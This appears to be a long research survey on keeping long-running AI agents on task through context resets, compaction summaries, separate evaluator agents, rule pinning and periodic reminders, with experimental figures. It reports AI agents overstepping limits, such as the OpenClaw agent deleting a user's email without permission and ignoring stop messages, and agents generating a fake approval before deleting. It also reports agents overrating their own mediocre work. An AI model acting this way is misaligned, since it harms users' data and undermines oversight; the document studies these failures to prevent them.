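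Stopping early is a failure to pursue the goal to the end, but it has a different cause from the drift in the trading experiments. Removing resets because a model no longer stops early is reasonable, but the model may still copy its own mistakes or violate a side constraint at hour ten. Anthropic's reports do not measure either problem.

### What a separate evaluator adds

Anthropic's 2026 harness divides the work among three agents. A planner expands a short request into a full product specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator tests the result. Anthropic added the evaluator because agents tended to praise their own work even when it was plainly mediocre.

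In the first version, the generator worked on one feature at a time. Before it wrote any code, it and the evaluator agreed on a list of checks the feature had to pass. The list for a video game level editor had 27 checks. The evaluator then clicked through the running application as a user would. If any score fell below a fixed threshold, the generator had to try again with detailed feedback.

Anthropic compared this harness with a single agent by asking both to build a program for making retro games. The single agent's program looked plausible, but the characters in its games did not respond to the keyboard. The harness produced a playable game with some flaws. But the harness cost more than 20 times as much, and its planner gave it a more ambitious specification, so the comparison cannot show how much the evaluator contributed.

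The evaluator needed several rounds of adjustment because early versions identified real faults but rated them too minor to matter. Anthropic found it much easier to make a separate evaluator strict than to make the generator critical of its own work.

When an agent has drifted, a reset leaves the agent's changed files in place, but an evaluator can inspect them and send the bad ones back. The evaluator's context does not contain the reasoning that led to the changes, so it has no record of bad decisions to copy. In Prabaker and Wilson's account, the evaluator could also ask the generator to throw away the current version and start again, which resets the work instead of the context.

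An evaluator can enforce only the requirements it has been given, using the evidence it has access to. One that checks whether the shop works may miss an edit in the payments folder. It can catch that edit if it has the user's rules and a list of changed files. It would also need the record of approvals to check whether the agent asked before deleting something.

Newer models have reduced the need for this kind of checking. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic stopped dividing the work into features and moved the evaluation to the end of the build. The generator worked coherently for more than two hours on a music-production program. The evaluator still found that users could not move audio clips along the timeline and that the recording button did not record. Anthropic concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when the model cannot reliably do a task alone.

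All of these are engineering reports, not controlled trials of drift. The teams changed models, prompts and harnesses together, mostly judged the results by eye and from logs, and did not count how often agents broke a rule with and without resets. Zaninotto (2026) audited 246 open-source repositories for *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* and found very little proper measurement of any kind. The main exception was a comparison of eight harnesses running the same model on 25 tasks, where success ranged from 68% to 88%, a difference of only five tasks.

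### What a reset costs

The most obvious cost is rereading. After a reset, the agent has to load the handoff and reopen the files it was working on, which takes time. However, a reset can still reduce the total number of tokens, because later requests no longer carry the old history. A run of n steps without resets sends the kn(n+1)/2 tokens given earlier, where k is the number of tokens each step adds. If the harness resets every m steps and each new session needs s tokens of startup material, the total is

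n × [s + k(m+1)/2]

which is smaller whenever s is less than k(n−m)/2. Suppose the coding agent reached 640,000 tokens in 640 steps of 1,000 tokens each. Without resets, it would have sent about 205 million tokens. With a reset every 160 steps and 30,000 tokens of startup material, it would have sent about 71 million. The saving in money would be smaller, because providers charge much less for text that is already in the cache.

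Anthropic nevertheless lists extra tokens, delay and a more complicated harness as drawbacks of its resets. It probably includes tokens because the alternative was compaction, which also shortens the history but doesn't require an agent in a new session to work out where the task stands.

A reset can also discard information the agent later needs. The coding agent may have kept an odd-looking function because two other modules depend on it. If the handoff omits the reason, the next session may remove the function and break both modules. It may also repeat an approach that already failed. A good handoff therefore includes the reasons for important decisions and a list of failed approaches. Prabaker and Wilson recommend a short description of the project and a dated log of what the agent tried, which bugs it found and whether each fix worked.

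It is hard to predict which details an agent will need. Anthropic gives this as a reason for storing the complete record of a session outside the context, where the harness can retrieve any part of it. A reset then no longer destroys the history, but the agent in the new session still needs some indication that there is something to look for.

Agents may rarely retrieve cleared material. Some of the harnesses that Fan and colleagues tested let the agent retrieve tool outputs that had been cleared, but in more than half of the 64 settings with this feature, no agent used it. Adding it to a harness that only cleared old outputs improved success in 15 comparisons, reduced it in 14 and made no difference in three. This shows that the agents could manage without old tool outputs, many of which they could have obtained again by rereading a file. It is weaker evidence that agents can manage without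 the reasons behind a decision, which may not exist anywhere else.

A mistake may also return after a reset. In *The State of Context Engineering*, Breunig (2026) describes Gemini 2.5 Pro playing the video game *Pokémon Red*, where the player has to give a thirsty guard a drink. The model spent many hours looking for tea, which works only in a later remake. Breunig uses this as an example of an error in the context that the model cannot get past. Clearing the context would have removed the record of the search, but the idea probably came from training data about the remake, so a new session could easily have looked for tea again. Including "there is no tea in this version" in the handoff would have been more useful than clearing the context alone.

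The handoff can also carry drift forward. Anthropic's initialising agent sometimes wrote lists of hundreds of features, and Prabaker and Wilson say that this forced later sessions to carry out the agent's mistaken design decisions. Each session was following its instructions, which were wrong. As with the false note about deletions, a new session cannot see the evidence against a false sentence in a handoff.

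Each way of reducing this risk has a drawback. A person can write the handoff, but that takes attention that an unattended run is supposed to save. The harness can rely on facts it collects itself, such as test results and lists of changed files, but these leave out the agent's reasons. It can also have a separate agent check the handoff against the original specification. In every case, the new session should receive the user's own words along with the handoff so that it can detect conflicts between them.

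### Advice for current models

By the second half of 2026, Anthropic's guide to Claude Code advised users to clear the context between unrelated tasks and after two failed corrections on the same point, rather than at fixed intervals. After the failed corrections, it advised them to write a better prompt that included what they had learned. The guide said that this "almost always outperforms" a long session full of corrections, but gave no figures.

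This advice fits the evidence that models copy their own earlier output and keep returning to rejected proposals. But it depends on someone noticing the failed corrections. On an unattended twelve-hour job, the harness would need another signal, such as repeated test failures or an evaluator's objections.

The same guide recommends a planned reset before large pieces of work. The user first has the agent ask questions and write a specification, then starts a new session to carry it out. Because the reset comes before implementation, there is no long record of work to lose, and the user can read the whole specification. Thariq (2026) writes in *Using Claude Code* that clearing the context by hand takes more work because the user has to write a new brief, but the new context then contains only what the user considers relevant.

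Other practitioners still use regular resets. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has run hundreds of agents on one codebase for weeks and says its system needs "periodic fresh starts" to counter drift and tunnel vision.

ZenML, which keeps a database of such systems, says a judge agent decides at the end of each cycle whether to continue, and the next cycle starts with a clean context. Neither account measures how much drift the fresh starts prevent.

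When an audience member proposed fixed context lengths at which a model's work starts to degrade, Prabaker and Wilson did not endorse them. Wilson advised testing both fresh sessions and a continuous one on the actual task. The better option can change with each model, so a harness that needed resets in 2025 may not need them now.

Anthropic has removed other supports for similar reasons. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company deleted more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. A developer who wants to drop resets should also check whether the agent still follows its side constraints late in a run, because a coding agent can delete files without permission and still pass every test.

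## What does a summary keep, and what does it drop?

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted that the AI agent OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, had started deleting her email without permission. Yue had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". In a reply that the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue explained that this had worked well on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction".

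This explanation is Yue's own, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) notes, and it may be incomplete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had earlier deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, and wondered afterwards if she had missed one. Compaction also doesn't obviously explain why the agent carried on after she wrote "Do not do that" and "Stop don't do anything", since those were new messages. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers told her a plain "stop" is OpenClaw's built-in command for halting the agent. She eventually ran to the computer that hosted the agent and shut it down there.

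### How compaction works

For the hypothetical coding agent, compaction would go as follows.

1. The context reaches the harness's threshold. In Inspect, an agent-testing tool from UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute), this is 90% of the context window by default. Pi checks after each turn, and also compacts in the middle of a turn if the context overflows.
2. The harness sends the older history to a model and asks for a summary. In Pi, as Earendil explains, this is a separate request with its own system prompt, so a different model can write the summary.
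3. The harness puts the summary in place of the older history, after the system prompt and tool definitions and before any recent messages that it keeps.
4. The agent continues from there. If the context fills up again, the next summary covers the previous summary and whatever came after it.

Some harnesses add material back after a compaction. According to Anthropic, Claude Code rereads up to five of the files that the agent has used, choosing the most recently modified. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, the agent gets only a reference to it.

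A summary's contents depend partly on the prompt used to request it. Wang and colleagues reprint two of these prompts. Anthropic's calls for anything that would help the work continue, such as its current state, the next steps and lessons learned. Pi's sets out fixed sections, including one for the user's constraints and preferences.

The summary is very short in either case. When Wang and colleagues compacted histories of 100,000 tokens, the summaries were on average 182 times shorter, and hardly any longer than summaries of 10,000-token histories. If a summary shortened everything by that factor, the coding agent's 60 tokens of goal and rules would shrink to a third of one token, so the rules survive only if the summarising model selects them.

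### Do agents break the rules that a summary drops?

Wang and colleagues rebuilt the inbox case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and Pi's summarising prompt, which OpenClaw uses. The inbox held 460 emails, totalling about 157,000 tokens, and the harness compacted the context once it passed 100,000 tokens. The delete tool had no approval step, so the user's instruction was the only safeguard.

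The agent ran up to the point of compaction 20 times. It then continued from each summary in five sessions, each with a different message, such as "Keep going". None of the messages permitted deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions.

Five of the 20 summaries kept the rule, and these were used in 25 of the sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the rule (37%). This comparison is more informative than comparing the agent's behavior before and after compaction, because after compaction the agent was also further through the inbox, and no agent reached that stage with its full history. But it relies on only five summaries that kept the rule, which is a very small sample.

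When the first message after compaction restated the rule, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one, it generated a statement that resembled an approval, then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while already calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails. One possible reason is that a summary can change the goal as well as drop a rule. In a session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. A restated rule would then conflict with the summary's version of the task.

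*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested more models on shorter tasks. The agent received a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, did some routine work, and was then asked to do something the rule forbade. Across nine tasks and seven models, no agent broke its rule while the full history was in the context. After a single compaction, agents broke it in 30% of runs. The rate ranged from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Agents that never received the rule did the forbidden thing 47% of the time.

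The violations came from runs where the summary dropped the rule. Three models judged 81 compacted runs by majority vote. Agents broke the rule in none of the 18 runs where the summary kept it and in 40% of the 63 where the summary dropped it. In a larger count that included runs with hostile text in the history, the violation rates were 0% and 38%.

Chen also edited summaries by hand to check that the missing rule was the cause. With GLM-5.1 as the agent, violations occurred in 60% of runs when the summary lacked the rule and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. The model also obeyed the rule throughout an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens. This is strong evidence that dropping a rule from a summary can cause violations, at least when the next request invites one.

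The effect was much larger for company conventions than for ordinary safety norms. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for rules such as a spending limit or a ban on emailing outsiders, but by only six points for rules such as those against deleting a production database or revealing someone's social security number. Because of their training, models often refuse to violate safety norms even without a rule. The coding agent's ban on touching the payments folder is a convention of this project, so the model's training would not make up for losing it.

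### What decides whether a rule survives?

To measure how often summaries keep such rules, Wang and colleagues wrote 15, such as "use metric, not imperial", and put each one in the first user message of 50 long histories of three types. GPT-5.4 judged whether the summary still contained the rule. The table gives the share of rules kept. The histories were 220,000 tokens long for GPT-5.4-mini and 100,000 for the other models.

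| Summarising model and prompt | Tool use | Web research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

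Wang and colleagues report that an average of 17% of the rules were kept. That average also includes two methods that don't ask a model for a summary. One keeps only the last five turns, the other deletes less informative words, and both kept almost none of the rules. GPT-5.4-mini averaged about 50%, and the three open-weight models about 9%.

The chat results probably understate how many rules summaries keep. Each chat history joined about 128 separate conversations, so a rule from the first could easily look irrelevant by the end. The 100,000-token web-research histories were single tasks, yet the open-weight models still kept at most 19.6% of the rules. With Pi's prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept nearly every rule in its longer web-research histories, even though each joined two tasks.

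A rule's position in the history strongly affected whether the summary kept it. With gpt-oss-120b and Pi's prompt, summaries of the tool-use histories kept 36% of the rules in the first user message, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those in the last message. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the rule and the request for a summary, which comes at the end. When they halved the history to 50,000 tokens, summaries kept 59% of the rules in the first message, while the share kept from the last message barely changed. This is a problem for users who state all their rules at the start and then leave the agent to work.

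Emphasizing a rule made summaries a little more likely to keep it. With gpt-oss-120b and Anthropic's prompt, adding "This is an important constraint" raised retention from 9% to 22%. Adding that the rule applied for the rest of the session raised it to 18.5%, and using both raised it to 24%. Summaries tended to keep rules about how to work, such as searching the web before answering, least often.

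Chen found that which model writes the summary can matter more than which model acts on it. The next table gives the share of runs in which the agent broke a company convention, with 15 runs for each pair of models.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

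GLM-5.1, which had seemed immune to the problem, broke the rules in about half of its runs when it worked from another model's summary. The model reading the summary also has some effect, since Claude was less likely than DeepSeek to break a rule after reading a DeepSeek summary. Testing an agent's obedience with its full history is therefore a poor way to predict how it will behave after compaction, and developers need a new test when they change the summarising model.

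Shorter summaries also keep fewer rules. As Chen reduced the length limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Chen deliberately used tight limits in the main tests, and most harnesses allow more than 15 words. The 30% violation rate is therefore evidence that the problem exists, but it doesn't predict the rate in ordinary use.

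Compacting earlier, while the history is still short, should preserve more rules each time. In Wang and colleagues' tool-use histories, the best summaries kept about 90% of the rules at 10,000 tokens. But an agent that compacts earlier must do so more often, and each new summary can lose a rule that the last one kept. In Chen's tests, violations rose from zero to 78% over four rounds of compaction. Neither study measures which effect is larger over a twelve-hour run.

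### Long runs with good scores and missing rules

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied runs long enough for many compactions. They gave agents three kinds of work: reproducing the results of machine-learning papers, rebuilding a program from a running copy and its documentation, and training a small language model. They used one open-source harness, OpenCode, and set it to compact at various points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens.

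The threshold had little effect on the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and about twice at the highest. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, did worse on the research papers when it compacted early, scoring 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more. Salle and colleagues used only three papers and two programs for the first two kinds of work, with two runs per setting, so they could have missed small effects.

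None of the four alternatives tested did consistently better than having the agent summarise its own history. Saving the full history to a file for the agent to consult did not improve results. Having Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, write the summaries made no clear difference to Opus 4.6 on the research papers but lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43.

The scores hold up because the agent's progress is on disk. After a compaction, it can reread its code and work out most of what the summary left out. The coding agent can likewise reread its 60 rewritten modules, but its three rules exist only in the user's first message.

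The opening message of ProgramBench, a program-rebuilding task, forbids copying the original program or using the internet, and requires an original implementation. In this harness, the summary replaces that message. Salle and colleagues checked every summary for the three rules.

| Model | Rules missing, out of three | Summaries with no rules left |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
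| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |

The summarising prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, but the first summary in a run was missing 0.92 rules on average, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Once a rule is missing from a summary, later summaries cannot recover it, because nothing in the context restates it. Part of the rise may come from the mix of models. The two GPT models lost more rules and also compacted more often, so they produced a larger share of the late summaries.

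In these long runs, losing a rule did not clearly lead to breaking it. Salle and colleagues took runs with no violations before the first compaction and checked each rule after each summary. Agents broke a rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases where the summary had dropped it and 0.3% where it had not, a difference that could easily be chance. Every run in Chen's experiment ended with a request that the rule forbade, but a ProgramBench agent may go a long time without a chance to break a rule. Losing a rule does harm only if the situation it covers comes up again and the agent would not have followed the rule anyway.

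For Opus 4.6, compaction explains very few of the violations. In 10 of the model's 12 runs with a violation, the agent broke a rule before its first compaction. Violations may even affect compaction, since Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may be less likely to restate it.

Salle and colleagues then studied 44 sessions with at least one compaction from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between users and coding agents. They found 269 constraints that users had stated earlier and that still applied. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost only 6% of the requirements about what to build, compared with 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of the limits on what the agent could change. The last two kinds are harder to recover because they leave no trace in the files. Running the program reveals a missing feature, but not that the user wanted to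 approve each deletion.

Half of the dropped constraints that Salle and colleagues followed up did not come up again in the session. Among the constraints that did come up, agents violated 7 of 24 dropped ones (29%) and 26 of 137 kept ones (19%). This difference is again too small to rule out chance. Most of the violations were of constraints that the summary had kept, so a perfect summary would have prevented only a minority of the violations.

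### Why one study finds 17% and another 81%

These two figures measure different things, and both can be right. Wang and colleagues' 17% averages methods that range from useless to nearly perfect. The 81% comes entirely from Claude Code sessions, which probably used much better summarising models than most of those Wang and colleagues tested. In ProgramBench, the typical Opus 4.6 summary kept 83% of the rules, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4 and 9% for GPT-5.3-Codex. So even among recent models, the choice of model can produce a gap as large as the one between the two studies.

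The planted rules also differ from real users' constraints in position and content. Wang and colleagues put most of their rules at the very start of a history of 100,000 tokens or more, where summaries lose them most often. Real users add constraints throughout a session, sometimes shortly before a compaction. Many real constraints also describe what the agent is building, so a summary of the work tends to include them. A planted rule about metric units may be unrelated to the rest of the history.

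Summaries drop real constraints as well as planted ones. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real reports of software problems, using the records of agents that had worked on those problems. No summarising method kept more than 28.6% of them. These constraints appeared in the first message, and only open-weight models wrote the summaries, which again suggests that position and model are major causes.

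Finally, the judges applied different standards. Wang and colleagues' judge required the summary to state the rule as an instruction, although a paraphrase was enough. Salle and colleagues' judge also accepted a constraint that the summary clearly implied. A second, stricter judge put the share kept at about 75% instead of 81%. No experiment changes these factors one at a time, so their relative effects are uncertain.

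The overall average of 81% is too high for the coding agent. One of its rules is about how to work (ask before deleting) and two set limits (stay out of the payments folder, keep off the internet). At the SWE-chat rates, each has roughly a 64% chance of surviving a compaction. If the losses were independent, all three would survive about a quarter of the time. They probably aren't, since a summary that includes a section for the user's rules may well keep all of them.

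### Keeping the rules out of the summary

The simplest repair is to give the summarising model a firmer instruction. Wang and colleagues added one to Anthropic's prompt, telling the model to preserve every lasting constraint and state it explicitly. In the chat histories, retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3-30B-A3B. This is a large gain for one instruction, but most of the constraints were still lost. Developers who use Anthropic's API can replace the default prompt. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends this when the default summary drops something that a later turn needs, though someone first has to notice the omission.

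Pinning avoids the problem because the harness stores the chosen rules outside the summary and puts them back word for word after every compaction. In Chen's tests, pinning reduced violations to zero in all seven models. The pinned text took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. Unlike reminders at intervals, pinning adds text only when a compaction has removed the original.

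A pinned rule might make an agent too cautious, so Chen also tested requests that the rules allowed, such as emailing a colleague inside the company. Agents with a pinned rule carried out 99% of them, compared with 90% for agents that had the rule in their full history.

Wang and colleagues also have evidence that a summary with the rule restored can work better than the full history. In a test with six rules and realistic tools, gpt-oss-120b behaved correctly 73% of the time when given the full 100,000-token history with the rule at the top. It did so 32% of the time with a summary that had usually lost the rule, and 99.7% of the time when the researchers added the rule after the summary. Shortening the context was therefore harmless, and perhaps helpful, as long as the rule was there. Some of the benefit must come from placing the rule directly before the request, where the model is most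 likely to follow it.

Pinning works only for rules that someone has identified and can quote. In Chen's tests, each rule arrived in a separate message, but a real user may mention one in the middle of a paragraph about something else, or never state it because it seems obvious. The harness also needs a trusted way to change the list of pinned rules. If the user later allows the coding agent to delete old database files without asking, a pinned "ask before deleting" rule will still return after every compaction. The agent can't safely remove the rule based on text in its context, because that text could include a false claim that the user has withdrawn it.

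For the coding agent, the easiest form of pinning would be to keep the user's first message word for word. Chen compared several ways of shortening a history, and the only one that led to no violations kept the oldest turn along with the most recent ones. A reset with a handoff also restores the first message. Neither method preserves rules the user adds later.

Wang and colleagues' constraint extractor is meant to find lasting rules in user messages. As each message arrives, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads it with the agent's previous reply and the list of rules found so far. If the message contains a new lasting rule, the model adds it to the list in one sentence. After a compaction, the harness attaches the whole list to the summary. Across the three types of history, the list contained 90% to 95% of the planted rules, and agents then chose the permitted action at least 93% of the time,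 up from about 54%. Reading all the user messages in a 100,000-token history took at most 13 seconds.

The extractor was weakest on rules about which actions the agent may take. It found 88% of these on average and 83% in the chat histories, so it would sometimes miss a rule like "ask before deleting". It also reads only what the user writes, so it would have found nothing in Gamage's experiment, where the agent learned its rules from a policy file. Its instructions are to ignore doubtful cases, which keeps the list short but excludes rules that the user only implies. The 90% figure doesn't account for any false rules it might have added. Because the extractor never removes rules from the list, one that the user has withdrawn could stay there for the rest of the run.

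A developer can also put the rules in the system prompt, which most harnesses do not compact. Chen gave three models the same company conventions through different channels. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule came from a user message, 45 points when it came from a memory entry and 33 points when it came from a tool's output. The rate did not rise when the rule was in the system prompt, which was almost guaranteed because the harness never summarised that prompt.

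In Claude Code, the closest equivalent for users is the CLAUDE.md file in the project's main folder, which the harness reloads after a compaction. But according to Anthropic's documentation, rules for particular files and CLAUDE.md files in subfolders enter the conversation when the agent opens a matching file, and the next compaction summarises them along with everything else. If a user put the rule about payments in a CLAUDE.md file inside the payments folder, a compaction could remove it from the context until the agent opened a file there again.

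The system prompt does little to preserve rules given in conversation unless someone copies them into it. Yue gave her instruction in the chat. After the deletions, OpenClaw told her it had saved the instruction to its memory as a hard rule, and Tom's Hardware notes that this memory file survives compaction.

All of these repairs let the agent see the rule, but it may still disobey. The inbox agent deleted emails in 13 sessions even though the rule had been restated, and GPT-5 mini broke the login rule in Saebo and colleagues' experiment even though the rule was in the system prompt at every step. Anthropic says that Claude treats CLAUDE.md as context, not as enforced configuration. To block an action whatever the model decides, Anthropic recommends a hook, a check that the harness runs before a tool call. A hook could refuse every edit to the payments folder and hold every delete command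 until the user approves it, even if a summary had dropped both rules. Hooks are much less suited to rules that need judgement, such as ProgramBench's requirement that the implementation be original.

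## Does repeating the instructions hold an agent in place?

An agent can stop following a rule that is still in its context. Zhu and Yuan report a conversation in which the user told GPT-5.4 never to recommend a product costing more than $50. Eight turns later, it recommended $349 headphones. Periodic re-prompting, a form of continuous correction, is meant to prevent this by restating the goal, the rules or the plan at intervals.

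For the hypothetical coding agent, the harness might repeat the 60 tokens of goal and rules every 20 steps. At 1,000 tokens per step, a copy would always be within roughly the last 20,000 tokens, even when the original is 640,000 tokens back. The copy contains nothing new, so it can help only by being closer to the next decision and coming after the agent's earlier mistakes.

### What the reminder contains and who writes it

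Early work on this problem used chatbots. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Li and colleagues had pairs of chatbots talk to each other and found that LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5, both now long out of date, drifted from their system prompts within eight rounds. They attributed this partly to declining attention to the prompt. They compared remedies, including repeating the prompt and their own method of directly increasing the model's attention to it.

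An agent can also write its own reminders. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (2025), published by the company behind the general-purpose agent Manus, describes how Manus keeps a file called todo.md and rewrites it as it works, ticking off finished steps. A typical task took about 50 tool calls, and each rewrite put the current plan back at the end of the context. This technique, task-list recitation, adds little overhead and keeps the plan up to date. But it repeats the agent's version of the task, which may have drifted from the original instructions. The coding agent's list would probably include "fix the remaining tests" and might well leave out "ask before deleting".

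Fan and colleagues' harness also has the agent maintain a plan, but it shows the plan before every turn without storing it in the history, so outdated copies don't pile up. For weaker models, this planning system raised success because the agents kept going long enough to attempt an edit. For stronger models, it mainly saved money by cutting redundant checks after an edit, and accuracy changed little. Fan and colleagues switched off the planning instructions, the planning tool and the repeated display together, so the comparison doesn't show how much the repetition contributed.

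Reminders can also respond to events. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. In sessions of more than 15 tool calls, the agent would stop following instructions still in its system prompt. For example, it would stop running the tests after each edit, or declare a job finished with items left on its list. OpenDev's harness now checks for eight such conditions after each step. If the agent tries to finish early, the harness adds a short message listing the outstanding items.

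A second model can also decide what to repeat. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, added a memory agent that reads the last eight messages and keeps a list of requirements, facts and failed attempts. It then either writes a short reminder for the next step or adds nothing. In one airline task, a simulated customer claimed to have Gold status, although a tool had shown an ordinary membership. The agent believed the claim and paid compensation when it had no reminders. When the memory agent was added, it told the agent to rely on the verified record.

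*PM-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents remember to do things later, has one setup that lets the agent turn a regular "heartbeat" prompt on or off.

### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift levels off as a conversation gets longer. On their account, the level depends on the model, and reminders can lower it.

They measured drift by comparing a test model's predictions with those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference. Before producing a token, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could produce next. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

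D = Σ q(y) log(q(y) / p(y))

where q(y) is the test model's probability for token y and p(y) is the reference model's. In plain words, it is the average amount by which the test model overrates its own choices compared with the reference, on a logarithmic scale. It is zero if the two models agree exactly, and it has no upper limit. If the test model gives two words probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the reference gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 1.76.

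Dongre and colleagues describe how the divergence changes from one turn to the next with a recurrence:

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

Here g is the systematic change caused by imperfect memory, η is random noise, and δ is the effect of a reminder. If g is positive when the divergence is low and negative when it is high, the divergence tends towards a level at which the expected change is zero. To estimate this equilibrium, they fitted a straight line to the changes:

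D(t+1) − D(t) = a + bD(t) + noise

The average change in divergence D is zero when D = −a/b. A negative slope b means that high divergence tends to be followed by a fall, which the paper interprets as a restoring force.

The researchers ran two experiments with LLaMA-3.1-8B, LLaMA-3.1-70B and Qwen2-7B. In the first, a model rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules, such as using exactly three bullet points and an academic tone. Later messages asked for conflicting changes, such as adding a personal anecdote. In the reminder condition, the researchers restated the rules at turns 3 and 6. The second experiment used about ten turns of simulated customer-service conversations about shopping and flights from τ-bench. The test models played the customers, and the researchers gave reminders of the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7.

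In the τ-bench conversations, reminders lowered the average divergence by 7% for the 8B model, 6% for Qwen and 12% for the 70B model. Another model, o1, scored how well each reply fitted the customer's profile and goal. Reminders raised the average scores from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4.

The next table gives the estimated equilibria. They appear to come from the rewriting task, because the divergences in τ-bench were only about 6.

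| Model | Slope without reminders | Slope with reminders | Equilibrium without reminders | Equilibrium with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | −1.43 | −2.44 | 20.4 | 17.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | −1.05 | −1.01 | 14.8 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | −1.25 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Dongre and colleagues describe this as a consistent downward shift, but the 70B model's equilibrium rose. The size of the effect is also hard to determine, because another table in the paper lists the 8B model's divergence as 0.42 without reminders and 0.29 with them, figures that must be on a different scale.

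### Problems with the equilibrium

The regression would produce an equilibrium even if nothing were pulling the divergence back. If the divergence at each turn were an independent random draw around a fixed mean, m, high values would usually be followed by lower ones because high values are unusual. The fitted line would have a slope of −1 and an intercept of m, so the estimated equilibrium, −a/b, would just be the average. Several of the slopes in the table are close to −1. A slow upward trend hidden among large random swings would also give a slope near −1, and an eight-turn conversation provides only seven changes in which to detect it.

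The 8B model's slope with reminders raises a different problem, because a process that followed the fitted line would never settle at the equilibrium of 17.6. Under that line, the distance from equilibrium at the next turn is 1 + b, or −1.44, times the present distance. A divergence one unit above 17.6 would be followed by one 1.44 units below it, then by one about 2.1 units above it, and the swings would keep growing.

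On this account, if the slope is near −1, the force that pulls a high divergence down also pulls a low one back up. The benefit of a reminder would then be gone by the next turn unless the reminder kept acting from its place in the context. Dongre and colleagues observed an immediate drop in divergence after reminders for most models, but in some cases drift resumed later.

The experiments were also very different from a twelve-hour job. They lasted eight to ten turns, and the τ-bench runs measured the simulated customers, not the agents that served them. The reference model was GPT-4.1, so a divergence shows only that the test model's predictions differ from GPT-4.1's, not that it broke a rule. The two can diverge even when they give the same correct answer in different words.

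Some errors become more common only after hundreds of steps, so an eight-turn test could not have shown the increase. In Serval's 400-record task, Qwen3-8B also had to flag any record code that it had seen before. Runs made their first flagging error at a rate of about 2 per 1,000 steps in the first half and 11 per 1,000 in the second. The rate rose partly because the most widely separated repeats could appear only late in the run, but the model also began to flag new codes as repeats.

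Finally, a stable level of drift can still be unacceptable. Suppose the coding agent had a constant 2% chance of skipping the user's approval each time it deleted something. Its drift would be stable, but over 50 deletions it would have a 64% chance of deleting something without permission at least once.

### How often to remind an agent, and where

Serval ran the most tightly controlled comparison of reminder schedules. The harness placed a block of irrelevant text before each of 200 records and, in some conditions, added a short line with the correct count.

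| Text before each record | Runs with a counting error |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant block | 15 of 20 |
| Irrelevant block and neutral text as long as the reminder | 19 of 20 |
| Irrelevant block and the correct count | 0 of 20 |

A single reminder worked much less well. In another condition, the harness gave the correct count only once, right after the first error. Of the 15 runs that made an error, five never returned to the right count and one returned only briefly. Four recovered but later went wrong again, four stayed correct to the end, and one had too few steps left to judge. Where the reminder failed, the model again continued from its own wrong number.

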